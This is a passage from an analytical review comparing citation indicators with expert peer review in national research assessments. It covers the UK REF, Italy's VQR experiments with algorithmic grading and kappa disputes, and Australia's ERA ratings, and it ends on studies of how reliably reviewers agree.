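In *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, Pride and Knoth (2018) used the same REF results with a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. They matched 145,415 outputs to nearly 7 million citations and compared each department's median citation count with its grade point average. Neither measure automatically rises with department size. The highest correlation was 0.80, in chemistry.

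The choice of the median mattered a lot. In biology, the correlation was 0.80 with median citations and 0.19 with mean citations, probably because a few papers had extremely high citation counts. Pride and Knoth also tried other ways of combining the counts and left out those with lower correlations. Because they chose the median after seeing how well it matched the grades, the correlations in the next exercise are likely to be somewhat lower than their best figures.

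Their results for individual subjects also differ from Traag and Waltman's. Using citations up to the time of the REF, they found a correlation of 0.61 in physics, where Traag and Waltman found 0.86, and 0.76 in mechanical engineering, where Traag and Waltman found 0.39. So whether a subject looks suitable for metrics depends partly on the indicator, the database and how one summarises the panel's grades. The engineering panel had chosen not to receive citation data, so the agreement there can't have come from consulting the counts supplied to other panels.

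When Pride and Knoth used the medians to predict rankings in the ten most cited subjects, their predictions were off by an average of 7 places in lists of about 45 departments. In mechanical engineering, Brighton came third on citations but sixteenth in the REF.

A prediction made in advance is a stricter test, since nobody can adjust the indicator to fit the result. Before the REF 2014 results came out, Mryglod's group published forecasts for four subjects using the departmental h-index, the largest number h such that a department has h papers with at least h citations each. In their follow-up, *Predicting Results of the Research Excellence Framework using Departmental h-Index* (2015), Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues called the predictions "wildly inaccurate". The correlations with the panels' grades for outputs were ordinary, from 0.39 in physics to 0.71 in chemistry and sociology. But the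 forecasts of which departments would rise or fall relative to 2008 were close to worthless, with correlations between −0.33 and 0.20.

Changes are harder to predict than levels because most of what the two measures agree on stays the same from one exercise to the next. In the earlier example with 50 papers per department, suppose the department parts have a correlation of 0.9 between successive exercises. The variance of their change is then only 0.02, and the correlation between changes in the two measures is (0.02 + 0.008)/(0.02 + 0.036) = 0.50, compared with 0.88 for levels. Much of the agreement in department-level studies may therefore reflect a stable, already known order of universities, and such agreement is of little use to a government that wants to reward improvement.

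In *Journal metrics as predictors of Research Excellence Framework 2021 results*, Pölönen, Guns and Engels scored 154,826 articles from REF 2021 by journal, using two measures. One was Finland's national classification, in which expert panels assign journals to levels, and the other was a field-normalised citation indicator for journals. Across 133 universities, the average Finnish score accounted for 80% of the variation in average REF grades, equivalent to a correlation of 0.89, and the citation indicator accounted for 60%. Because these are averages, a university's size can't explain the result. The relationships were much weaker across 1,355 departments, and Pölönen and colleagues advise against using journal measures at that level. They had not yet separated the fields, so some of the variation may come from differences between subjects.

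Department averages can't establish whether REF panels simply reward articles in prestigious journals, which is one possible explanation for the agreement. In *Judging a book by its cover*, Selby and Firth (2023) tried to estimate how much journals explain REF 2014 results. They call this a problem of "ecological inference", which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. If a department published 70% of its outputs in prestigious journals and earned 4* for 40% of all its outputs, the 4* rate among the prestigious articles could be anything from 14% to 57%. Among the other outputs, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

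### When is the department the right unit?

Traag and Waltman argue that HEFCE was wrong to test citation indicators on individual papers instead of whole institutions. The REF exists to judge the research of institutions, so an indicator that misjudges individual papers may still be good enough if its errors cancel out when the papers are added up. This argument is convincing for funding formulas, because a funder who pays by the department has no reason to care which of the department's papers earned the money.

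The same argument counts against using department-level results for smaller decisions. Averaging helps little when a hiring committee reads five papers by each candidate, and not at all when someone is choosing between two papers. HEFCE's low paper-level correlations are more relevant to both decisions.

Harzing would go further and assess only whole universities, because the money goes to universities and they can divide it internally. Each score would then be based on more papers, but students and researchers would lose the comparisons by subject that are part of the REF's value to them. A larger sample also doesn't remove differences in citation habits between fields, as the case of the London School of Economics shows.

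The highest correlations, such as the 0.86 for physics, come from papers that universities had already selected for the REF. But preparing submissions accounted for £212 million of the cost of REF 2014, and panel members' time for only £19 million, so indicators would save much money only if they covered everything a university published. When the publisher Elsevier tried something like this after REF 2014, it found correlations of only about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine. Traag and Waltman think the most likely reasons for these lower correlations include the use of all publications, a different database and a different classification of fields.

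Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2019), in *Like-for-like bibliometric substitutes for peer review*, tried to build an indicator that needs no submissions. They used all of a university's articles in a field to estimate how likely each was to reach a given level of citations worldwide, then chose the level at which the predicted share of top papers equalled the 4* share on average across universities. Because they set the averages to match, the indicator should be judged by how closely the two shares agree at individual universities. Some of the disagreement may come from the REF's rules. In 2014 each researcher could submit at most four outputs, so a group whose members had each written more than four excellent papers could not get credit for all of them. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito concluded that a citation indicator could replace the panels in many fields, but only after more research on when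 it works.

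## Did Italy's experiments show that indicators can stand in for reviewers?

In the UK studies, citations played at most a small part in the grades they were compared with. In Italy, indicators and reviewers both produced official grades, so ANVUR, the agency in charge, needed to know whether the two methods would give the same article similar grades. It tested this on random samples of articles from two of its national assessments, the VQRs. ANVUR sent each article to two reviewers, so the data also show how well reviewers agree, which Traag and Waltman could only simulate for the UK.

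### A grade from an algorithm or from reviewers

The first VQR covered research from 2004 to 2010, and ANVUR published the results in July 2013. Each university researcher submitted three outputs, and the panels placed every output in one of four classes. Excellent work, meant to be in the top 20% worldwide, scored 1. Good work (the next 20%) scored 0.8, acceptable work (the next 10%) scored 0.5, and anything in the bottom half scored 0.

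In the humanities and most of the social sciences, reviewers read everything. In the sciences, engineering and medicine, an algorithm graded most of the journal articles. Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Do they agree?*, describe how it worked:

1. The panel compared the article's citations up to the end of 2011 with those of articles worldwide from the same field and year, and put the article in one of four classes (top 20%, next 20%, next 10%, bottom half).
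2. It classified the journal in the same way by its impact factor.
3. It looked up the two classes in a four-by-four grid. If they roughly agreed, the grid gave the grade.
4. If they conflicted, for example because a little-cited article had appeared in a leading journal, the article went to two reviewers, who could see the citation count and the impact factor.

Economics and statistics had a simpler rule. The panel ranked the journals itself, and each article received the grade of its journal.

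The second VQR, for 2011 to 2014, replaced the grids with a formula, which Checchi, Ciolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Have You Read This?*, set out. Let C be the share of articles in the same field and year that the article equals or beats on citations, and let J be the same for its journal's impact. An article reached the top class if

C + bJ > a

Each panel chose b, the weight on the journal, and raised it for newer articles, which had had less time to collect citations. In physics, b rose from 0.4 for articles from 2011 to 1.5 for those from 2014. For the top class to cover 10% of the possible combinations of C and J, a must equal 1 + b − √(0.2b), which is about 1.12 for 2011 and 1.95 for 2014. A 2011 physics article in a middling journal (J = 0.5) had to be among the 8% most cited to reach the top class. A 2014 article in the same journal could not reach it through the formula even if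 it was the most cited in the world. Its best chance was for the panel to treat the mismatch between its citations and its journal as a conflict and ask reviewers.

ANVUR called this combination a "dual system of evaluation". Averaging the two kinds of grade is fair only if reviewers and the algorithm would, on average, give the same articles the same grades. If reviewers scored articles 0.2 lower on average, a department with a quarter of its articles under review would average 0.05 less than an equally good department with none. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) reports that the share of articles with conflicting indicators ranged from 0.9% to 26.5% across fields in the first VQR.

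Reviewers also gave lower scores on average than the algorithm did. In the assessment itself, this doesn't prove that reviewers were stricter, because they graded different work, including all the books. Testing that requires having both methods grade the same articles.

### The two experiments

ANVUR randomly sampled journal articles within each field that used indicators, taking about a tenth overall (9,199 of 99,005 in the first experiment and 7,667 of 77,159 in the second). The algorithm graded each article, and two panel members each chose an anonymous reviewer. The panel then combined the two reviews into one grade. As in the assessment, the reviewers could consult citation and journal data, so the experiments can't show how well the algorithm would match reviewers who had only the article.

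The first experiment ran alongside the assessment, and outside economics the reviewers couldn't tell which articles belonged to it. The second began after the assessment had finished. Reviewers knew they were taking part, and some refused, which left 503 articles without a peer-review grade. These made up 15% of the sample in medicine and 1% in physics. Baccini and colleagues warn that the second experiment's results may not hold for all submitted articles.

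ANVUR measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. In the first experiment, a disagreement between "excellent" and "good" counted as 80% agreement. The table gives the kappas that Baccini and colleagues later recalculated for the articles the algorithm could grade.

| Field | First experiment: algorithm and reviewers | First experiment: two reviewers | Second experiment: algorithm and reviewers | Second experiment: two reviewers |
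|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Medicine | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Agriculture and veterinary science | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Earth sciences | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Chemistry | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Economics and statistics | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| All fields in the experiment | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

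Including the articles with conflicting indicators slightly lowers the overall kappa between two reviewers in the first experiment, to 0.27. The figures in the second experiment are lower partly because it used five classes rather than four, which gave raters more ways to disagree.

Economics had by far the highest kappa in the first experiment, but even there the two methods often disagreed. They put 311 of the 590 articles (53%) in the same class, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Without credit for near misses, kappa falls from 0.54 to 0.37. The journal ranking rated 198 articles as excellent, and peer review rated 116 as excellent. The average scores were still close, at 0.56 and 0.54, because peer review put far more articles in the second class. Mixing the two methods would therefore have had little effect on an economics department's average, but it would have distorted the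 count of its excellent articles.

### Seven years of argument over a kappa of 0.34

ANVUR's official report of 2013 called the agreement "more than adequate" and concluded that it fully justified using both methods. Ancaiani and colleagues (2015), several of them ANVUR staff, presented the results again in *Evaluating scientific research in Italy* and found a "fundamental agreement". They also noted that reviewers generally agreed less with each other than with the algorithm, and argued that combining one peer review with indicators could be more reliable than the usual practice of combining two peer reviews.

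Bertocchi and colleagues made a stronger claim about economics and statistics, calling indicators and peer review "close substitutes" in a 2013 working paper that was nearly identical to an appendix of the economics panel's report. The journal version, *Bibliometric evaluation vs. informed peer review* (2015), described the agreement as "fair to good" but still told assessment agencies that they could feel confident about using indicators.

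Baccini and De Nicolao, who worked at two of the universities that ANVUR assesses, disputed both conclusions. They had asked ANVUR for the raw data in February 2014 and received no reply, so they used the published tables. They objected first to the word "adequate", because of five published scales for interpreting kappa, two describe 0.34 as "fair" and three as "poor" or "unacceptable". They also objected that ANVUR had treated statistical significance as a sign of agreement. With thousands of articles, even a tiny kappa differs significantly from zero.

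The point about significance is right, but the scales are weak evidence. They are conventions for describing kappa values in words, and by the same conventions two expert reviewers agree even less well than a reviewer and an indicator do. Baccini and De Nicolao also misread kappa when they wrote that a value of about a third means that about a third of the grades agree.

Their second objection, to the economics result, was more damaging. Because the journal ranking graded every article in the assessment, any economist who received an article to review could infer that it belonged to the experiment. The reviewers also had the journal ranking, so they knew the grade that theirs would be compared with. When the two reviewers disagreed, members of the panel that had drawn up the ranking decided the grade. Baccini and De Nicolao estimate that this happened for at least 326 of the 590 articles.

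The second experiment partly tested this objection, because economics now followed the same procedure as the other fields. Kappa in economics fell by 43%, from 0.54 to 0.31. It also fell by about 30% in biology and medicine, where the procedure for combining reviews had not changed in this way, so the special procedure probably explains only part of the fall in economics. The special procedure also didn't guarantee a high kappa, since the first experiment's kappa was only 0.29 in economic history, which the same panel handled, though that sample had just 37 articles.

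Bertocchi and colleagues published a comment in 2016, and the critics replied. In a 2017 letter, Baccini and De Nicolao raised a third problem, that ANVUR had excluded articles with conflicting indicators when it calculated its kappas and had not said so. In the first experiment, 1,602 articles, or 17% of the sample, had conflicting indicators. *Reply to the letter on Ancaiani et al.* (Benedetto and colleagues, 2017) corrected a figure for economics from 0.61 to 0.54, attributing the mistake to an error in editing a table. It also confirmed 0.34 as the overall kappa, where ANVUR's report had given 0.38.

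ANVUR released the anonymised data in April 2019, four weeks after a new request. This let Baccini and colleagues reproduce most of ANVUR's estimates and examine the missing articles. In the first experiment, reviewers had agreed with each other less about the missing articles (0.19) than about the rest (0.28), which suggests that the missing articles were harder to judge. Counting every article without a definite pair of grades as a disagreement lowers the overall kappa between the algorithm and peer review from 0.34 to 0.23 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.21 in the second.

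Whether to count articles with conflicting indicators depends on the experiment's purpose. The dual system never used the algorithm to grade these articles, so leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to check the grades it did give. A government that wanted to stop using reviewers would have to count them, because the algorithm does not grade them. ANVUR should have disclosed the omission in either case.

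Baccini and colleagues also rejected the claim that reviewers agree less with each other than with the algorithm. But when both comparisons use the same articles, the claim holds in seven of the ten fields in the first experiment. ANVUR went too far when it reported that this was "always" the case in the second experiment, because in psychology and economics the two reviewers agreed very slightly more with each other than with the algorithm.

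These kappas don't directly measure whether one method was more generous than the other, which matters most for fairness. Two methods can disagree often about individual articles and still give every department the same average. In economics, the national averages were nearly equal despite such disagreements. To validate the dual system, ANVUR would have had to show that the average difference between the methods was close to zero in every field, or correct for it.

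### Is an indicator as good as a second reviewer?

The comparison between the algorithm and a second reviewer has another flaw. ANVUR compared the algorithm with a grade that combined two reviews, but it compared each reviewer with only one other reviewer. Combining two reviews removes some of their random error, so the combined grade was easier to match than a single review.

Treating the kappas as correlations allows a rough correction. An indicator's correlation with a single reviewer is √((1 + ρ)/2) times its correlation with the average of two reviewers, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With ρ = 0.28, the factor is 0.80, and the algorithm's 0.34 becomes 0.27, practically the same as the 0.28 between two reviewers. In the second experiment, 0.26 becomes about 0.20, slightly below the 0.24 between reviewers. So the algorithm was probably about as good as a second reviewer, or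 slightly worse.

Traag and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing one of each article's two reviewers at random and measuring how closely the other reviewer's score, or an indicator, matched that reviewer's score. They used 4,560 articles from the second experiment, written by researchers at 78 universities, and the reviewers' original scores, which ran from 3 to 30. Two of the three authors work for ANVUR.

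For single articles, the typical gap was about 3 points for citations, journal indicators and the second reviewer alike. Averaging each university's articles within a field shrank the gaps, and in most fields indicators still did about as well as the second reviewer. Physics was the clearest exception, with a gap of 1.9 points for citations and 1.0 for the second reviewer. This fits poorly with the British findings, where citations had looked most like a substitute for a second panel in physics. Reviewers also had a smaller advantage in agricultural and veterinary science.

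Matching a second reviewer is a low standard when reviewers agree so little. Traag and colleagues fitted a line that predicts review scores from the indicator, then calculated the gaps between the predicted and actual scores. If the universities in a field differ little, even a useless indicator would leave small gaps, because the line would predict the field's average for every university. The results would be more informative with that average as a baseline, which would show how much the indicators and the second reviewer each improve on it.

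The samples were also small. Each university had an average of 58 articles, spread over as many as 11 fields, so averaging left much of the random error in single scores. A full assessment has about ten times as many articles, so any errors that averaging doesn't remove would stand out more. Traag and colleagues add that real assessments use more than one reviewer, so indicators may agree with peer review less than two full panels would agree with each other.

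### Italy's algorithm applied to British articles

Checchi and colleagues applied the formula from the second VQR to 139,468 journal articles that British universities had submitted to REF 2014 and compared the results with the REF panels' grades for outputs. Three of the five authors worked at ANVUR, which supported the project.

Checchi and colleagues' best-known result is a correlation of 0.9997 between the funding that universities received and what they would have received if the algorithm had graded their articles. This is much less impressive than it looks, because both sums grow with the number of staff and both include the same grades for research environment and impact on society, which make up 35% of the overall result. Without those grades, the correlation was 0.994.

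Comparing average grades is more informative because it leaves out size. The correlation for departments averaged 0.63 across all 36 subjects and 0.81 in the 18 subjects where the algorithm could grade at least 75% of the outputs.

| Subject | Share of outputs the algorithm could grade | Correlation of average grades |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 93% | 0.91 |
| Economics | 87% | 0.90 |
| Physics | 98% | 0.90 |
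| Mathematics | 91% | 0.78 |
| Computer science | 67% | 0.76 |
| Law | 30% | 0.61 |
| Modern languages | 28% | 0.00 |

In mathematics and computer science, these correlations are much higher than the 0.39 and 0.49 that Traag and Waltman found with citations alone. The Italian formula also uses the journal, which may bring it closer to the panels' judgment. But Checchi and colleagues used a different database and compared average grades instead of the shares of top-rated work, so the journal may not explain the higher correlations.

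They acknowledge making some rough choices. For example, about 5% of the articles fitted more than one Italian field and received different grades, and they kept the highest. They describe the study as a template for more thorough work, not as policy advice. The study supports using such a formula to compare British departments in subjects that publish mainly in journals. It does not justify Italy's dual system, because a correlation can't show whether the formula gives higher grades than a panel would.

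### How Italy gave up the algorithm

The algorithm lost its role in stages. ANVUR's *Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2020-2024* (2026), the final report on the latest assessment, sets out how the method for the sciences changed:

| Research period | Results | Role of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–10 | 2013 | Graded most articles directly |
| 2011–14 | 2017 | Assigned a provisional grade, with peer review in support |
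| 2015–19 | 2022 | Assigned a provisional grade in suitable fields, to inform the reviewers |
| 2020–24 | 2026 | None, though reviewers could consult citation data |

Baccini and colleagues make the second exercise sound less like peer review than ANVUR does. They say the algorithm still graded most articles in the sciences, and reviewers handled mainly the conflicting cases.

By the third exercise, the official method was informed peer review, in which experts read the work with the help of indicators. D'Angelo (2025) asks in the subtitle of *The 2015–2019 VQR, Italy's Third National Research Assessment* whether it was really a "DIY bibliometric exercise". In the sciences and medicine, each reviewer had to judge about 600 outputs on originality, rigour and impact, which would take 15 weeks of full-time work at one hour per output. D'Angelo also found that a purely citation-based exercise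 could largely predict the results, although the two rankings had important local differences.

The indicators could predict the reviewers' grades without any copying, since careful readers might favour the same articles that other researchers cite. But the workload makes copying more plausible, as does the provisional grade that many reviewers saw. The local differences suggest that at least some reviewers departed from that grade.

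The fourth exercise, which ANVUR opened in October 2023, removed the algorithm's last formal role. ANVUR approved the results on 2 April 2026 and published its final report on 28 May. Two reviewers now score each output from 1 to 10 on originality, methodology and impact, without knowing each other's identity. They then discuss their scores, and the agreed total determines the grade. Reviewers in the sciences can still see citation counts and journal indicators, but no formula turns these into a grade. Celletti, the exercise's coordinator, states in the presentation *The Italian research evaluation and the international context* (2026) that indicators cannot "automatically assign" an output to a class.

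ANVUR's main reason, by its own account, was that it wanted an expert, qualitative judgment that indicators support but do not replace. It also paid special attention to self-citations, to reduce the risk that opportunistic behaviour would affect the results. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich had already suggested in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019) that Italian researchers were citing one another to improve their statistics.

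International pressure probably mattered too. Celletti presents the change alongside the agreement of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which ANVUR was among the first to sign. Signatories commit to basing assessment on peer review and to abandoning inappropriate uses of journal indicators, especially the impact factor. Celletti does not cite the low kappas from ANVUR's own experiments as a reason for the change, so the fact that ANVUR dropped the algorithm is poor evidence that it came to accept its critics' reading of those results.

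The workload has hardly changed. In biology, outside experts wrote only 107 of the 33,882 reviews ANVUR counts. The panel had 58 members, so each wrote about 580 reviews on average. In medicine the average was nearly 590. Reviewers with that many articles to grade have a strong incentive to rely on the accompanying citation counts, with or without a formula. Repeating D'Angelo's comparison with the new grades would show whether they are any harder to predict from citations than the old ones.

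## What happened when Australia used citations in some fields and panels in others?

In Italy's experiments, reviewers and an algorithm graded the same articles. Australia's national assessment, Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), also used both peer review and citations, but it judged almost every field by only one of them. By the last round, the sciences had far better ratings than the humanities and social sciences, and critics asked whether the gap came from the research or the method.

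### How ERA rated a field at a university

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government agency that funds research, ran ERA in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018. Universities submitted all the eligible research their staff had published over six years, whereas British universities choose their best work for the REF. They assigned this research to 157 narrow fields within 22 broad ones. According to the ARC's *State of Australian University Research 2015–16* (2016), ERA rated a university in a field if it had at least 50 journal articles in that field or, in fields judged by peer review, 50 outputs of any kind, with a book counting as five. These "units of evaluation" did not have to match real departments.

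The ARC used citation analysis in psychology and in most of science, engineering and medicine. It used peer review in the humanities, the arts, most social sciences, computing and pure mathematics. In both cases, a committee of researchers chose the final rating, from 1 (well below world standard) to 5 (well above it), with 3 meaning at world standard.

In citation fields, the committee worked mainly from a citation profile. Its central figure was relative citation impact, the average of the field-normalised citations of the unit's papers. Since a few papers can dominate such an average, the committee also saw how many of the papers were among the most cited in the world. The Australian Research Council's *ERA 2023 Benchmarking and Rating Scale* (2022) gives two example profiles compiled from 2018 data:

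| | Unit A | Unit B | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 128.7 | 115.3 | |
| Relative citation impact | 6.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Papers among the 10% most cited | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| Papers in the more cited half | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The numbers of papers are fractions because universities could split a paper between fields. The full profiles also list how many papers fell into each band of citation impact. Calculating from those bands, the most cited 7% of unit B's papers accounted for at least 45% of its score of 4.1. The committee rated each unit without a formula, weighing the profile together with other evidence, such as research income, which could raise a borderline unit's rating but not lower it.

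In peer-reviewed fields, reviewers and committee members read from a sample of 30% of each unit's outputs. The reviewers wrote reports on the work's approach and contribution, and the committee relied mainly on them.

The two methods gave "world standard" different meanings. In citation fields, a relative citation impact of 1.0 is the world average. The Australian Research Council describes world standard as slightly higher than that, and left the exact level to the committees. Peer reviewers had no number to work from. A philosopher who had assessed for ERA wrote in a comment on Daily Nous' *Australia's Research Assessment Exercise* that the official terms meant "nothing at all", and described a rating of 5 as roughly the quality expected in certain leading journals. This is only one person's account, but it suggests a much higher standard than the average of everything published worldwide.

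### Did the citation fields rise faster?

The ARC's report on the 2015 round gives the number of units with each rating from 3 upwards in each broad field. Adding these up by method gives the following totals, which leave out ratings 1 and 2:

| | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation fields, rating 3 | 397 | 383 | 250 |
| Citation fields, rating 4 | 301 | 376 | 459 |
| Citation fields, rating 5 | 244 | 284 | 538 |
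| Peer-reviewed fields, rating 3 | 379 | 437 | 454 |
| Peer-reviewed fields, rating 4 | 207 | 218 | 291 |
| Peer-reviewed fields, rating 5 | 64 | 107 | 121 |

The totals count broad and narrow fields separately, so most papers contribute to two units. Pure mathematics is included with the citation fields because it belongs to the mathematical sciences.

Ratings rose faster in the citation fields, but only after 2012. Between 2010 and 2012, the number of units rated 4 or 5 grew by 21% in citation fields and 20% in peer-reviewed fields, and the number of 5s grew much faster in the peer-reviewed fields. Between 2012 and 2015, the number of 5s nearly doubled in citation fields but rose by only 13% in peer-reviewed fields. Among units rated at least 3, the share rated 4 or 5 rose from 58% in 2010 to 63% in 2012 and 80% in 2015 in citation fields, and from 42% to 43% to 48% in peer-reviewed fields.

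The Australian Research Council's *Research Quality* reports that 1,327 of 1,923 narrow units and 383 of 677 broad units received a 4 or 5 in 2018. That is 66% of all units, compared with 34% in 2010. *Do Australia's ERA discipline assessments really measure research excellence?* (2019), by Larkins, a former deputy vice-chancellor of the University of Melbourne, compares broad units in different subjects. Between 2012 and 2018, the share rated 4 or 5 rose from 43% (126 of 296) to 80% (259 of 323) in the sciences, but only from 27% (94 of 345) to 35% (124 of 353) in the humanities and social sciences. Larkins grouped the fields by subject rather than by method, so his figures don't continue the table exactly.

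### Four explanations

Australian research probably improved. The Australian Research Council's *ERA EI Review Final Report* (2021) reports that the number of Australian universities in the world's top 200 rose from seven to eleven in ten years, and that the number of highly cited Australian researchers more than tripled in six. But the count of highly cited researchers also relies on citations, so it can't show whether citations overstated the improvement. Quality alone also seems unlikely to have raised the ratings so quickly. The 2015 round covered research from 2008 to 2013 and the 2018 round covered 2011 to 2016, so half of the years were the same. If nothing changed in the shared years, a unit of constant size could raise its six-year average by 20% only if its three new years were about 40% better than the three they replaced. Universities could raise their ratings faster by hiring,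 because new staff brought their earlier publications with them.

Universities may also have become better at choosing fields for their papers. A paper with 12 citations scores 1.2 in a field with an average of 10, but 3.0 in a field with an average of 4. A university could also move weak papers out of a field until too few remained for a rating. This would help more in citation fields, where a university can calculate the effect in advance. In 2015 the committees left 29 of 2,460 units (about 1%) unrated, and the Australian Research Council attributes such cases to coding issues. With so few units affected, detected miscoding can't explain much of the rise. Milder reassignment would be hard to detect, and nobody has published an estimate of its effect. The 2021 review recommended letting committees exclude badly miscoded work and have the citation profile recalculated. Larkins also suggested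 that some of the apparent improvement came from "more professional administrative reporting structures", according to Campus Morning Mail's *Larkins warns*.

Larkins put more weight on the world benchmark. As researchers publish more papers that few people cite, the world average falls and units above it look better. If a unit's papers average 10 citations and the world average falls from 5 to 4, the unit's score rises from 2.0 to 2.5 without any change in its papers. The ARC's review accepted that the growth in little-cited papers was widening the gap between Australia and the world standard. IRU (2022), a group of Australian universities, thought this growth might have shifted the benchmark in citation fields but saw no sign of a shift in peer-reviewed fields.

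The size of this effect is unknown, because the ARC didn't publish the benchmarks that outsiders would need to calculate it. The ARC did compare 654 units that had received a 5 in 2018 with the most cited 10% of research organisations in their fields. It found that 44% of the units had less citation impact than this group, so a 5 didn't guarantee that a unit was among the world's best. The rest matched or beat the group, which is a much stricter benchmark than the world average, so a falling world average can't fully explain their high ratings.

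Harsh reviewing could explain why the peer-reviewed fields had lower ratings in every round. It less easily explains why the gap widened, because consistently harsh reviewers would still notice an improvement. They would have to become stricter as the research got better, which is possible if they judge a department against the best current work they know. Some history departments that had expected to do well in 2018 did not, and Campus Morning Mail's *HASS disciplines need numbers they can rely on* reports a suggestion that the reviewers followed academic fashion, though disappointed departments are not impartial about their reviewers.

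Computing allows a rough test of whether the assessment method affected ratings, because it is a technical field that ERA assessed by peer review. Among units rated at least 3 in 2015, 51% received a 4 or 5 in computing, compared with 76% in engineering. In psychology, which ERA assessed by citations, the share was 66%, compared with 48% across all peer-reviewed fields. Computing and psychology therefore look more like other fields assessed by the same method than their subjects might suggest. This is some evidence that the method mattered, but Australian computing may simply have been weaker than Australian engineering.

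### Why the ratings can't settle the question

Suppose the share of high ratings in a group of fields is the sum of two parts, the quality of the research (Q) and the leniency of the method (L). Let Δ stand for the change between 2012 and 2018. The difference between the gains of the two groups is then

(ΔQ₁ − ΔQ₂) + (ΔL₁ − ΔL₂) = 38 − 8 = 30 percentage points

where 1 stands for the sciences and 2 for the humanities and social sciences. Looking at changes removes any constant difference in quality or leniency. But the data only give the sum of the two brackets. If the sciences really improved by 30 points more, the ratings would look the same as if both groups improved equally and the citation standard became 30 points easier. More rounds of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would add another unknown change in quality and another in leniency.

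Rating a random sample by both methods, as Italy did, avoids this problem. If reviewers also rated a random sample of physics and chemistry units, both methods would be rating the same work, so its true quality would cancel out of the average difference between the ratings. If the difference between a unit's two ratings had a standard deviation of one point, only 100 units would be needed to estimate the average difference to within about 0.2 points. The test would work less well in the humanities, where citation databases miss much of the research, but it could cover economics and some other social sciences.

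The double grading would show which method was more lenient in one round. To find out whether the citation standard had become easier to meet, the ARC could have recalculated the 2018 profiles with the 2012 world averages, or asked the 2018 committees to rate some 2012 units without telling them the year.

The Australian Research Council's statements about comparing fields are hard to reconcile. Its report on the 2018 round called comparisons between disciplines inappropriate. But when Larkins published his analysis, the council replied that its committees' judgments were "broadly comparable across disciplines", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Australian research 'excellence' may be mirage, says study* (2019). Universities had reasons to compare disciplines anyway. Larkins argued that the results made science look like the better investment for a university that wanted to raise its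 standing. The direct financial stakes were small. According to the council's *Consultation Paper*, the money tied to ERA in 2016 was A$10.1 million, or 0.6% of the government's block grants for research.

### How ERA ended

The ARC's 2020–21 review found the fundamentals of ERA strong and recommended keeping both methods. It also acknowledged concerns that "world standard" was not well defined and might not mean the same thing under citation analysis as under peer review, but left the solution to a new working group. Larkins called this a missed opportunity. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Needed a new era for ERA*, he proposed separate exercises for the sciences and the humanities, with benchmarks from only the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

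The Australian Research Council (ARC) was more concerned that too many units had top ratings. In 2022 it consulted universities on new scales that would single out "world leading" research. As a compromise, its *ERA 2023 Evaluation Framework* (2022) kept the old scale for the 2023 round and set out a later pilot that would use a stricter scale to re-rate units with a 4 or 5. The ARC also planned to improve calibration between committees and, after the round, to investigate combining citation analysis with peer review, which might have given some fields both kinds of evidence.

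The round never took place. Jason Clare, who became education minister in 2022, told the ARC to stop preparing for it because universities were worried about the workload. He also commissioned Margaret Sheil, with Susan Dodds and Mark Hutchinson, to lead a review of the law that governs the ARC. Their final report, *Trusting Australia's Ability* (Australian Government Department of Education, 2023), recommended ending ERA and advised against replacing it with an exercise based on metrics, on the grounds that metrics are unreliable without expert interpretation.

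The government discontinued ERA in 2023. In 2024, the final report of the Australian Universities Accord, a wider review of higher education, recommended a new approach to research evaluation. Work on it was under way by May 2025 (Research on Research Institute, 2025).

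## How reliable are expert panels, and what do they go by?

The British and Italian comparisons mostly judged indicators by how well they matched reviewers' scores. That makes sense only if the scores are reliable, meaning that other experts would have given the same work similar scores. A reliable score can still be wrong, but a score that depends heavily on who reviewed the work can't be a very accurate measure of quality.

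### How often two reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, in which reviewers independently judged the same manuscript. Its main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than disagreement between reviewers. This averaged 0.34. In the studies that reported kappa, the average kappa was 0.17.

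Larger studies found less agreement, and giving them more weight lowers the average intraclass correlation to 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues therefore consider the studies that reported high reliability less credible. But their main average is somewhat too low, because they squared nine of the 44 results behind it. Those nine were ordinary correlations between reviewers, and the correlation between two interchangeable reviewers is already a measure of reliability.

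Reviewers of grant applications agree about as little. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications. Correcting every score for how harsh or lenient its reviewer usually was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Outside experts disagreed more than ordinary panel members did.

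Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores for the same application, but also the lowest reliability. Its applications had all received similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order. The REF may have the same problem, because its panels see mostly strong work.

In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) studied assessors who, like those in the REF, read published work. Two experts had independently scored, on a four-point scale, each of 716 biomedical papers funded at least partly by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. The two scores matched for 47% of the papers, compared with 40% expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.36.

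### Two committees for the same papers

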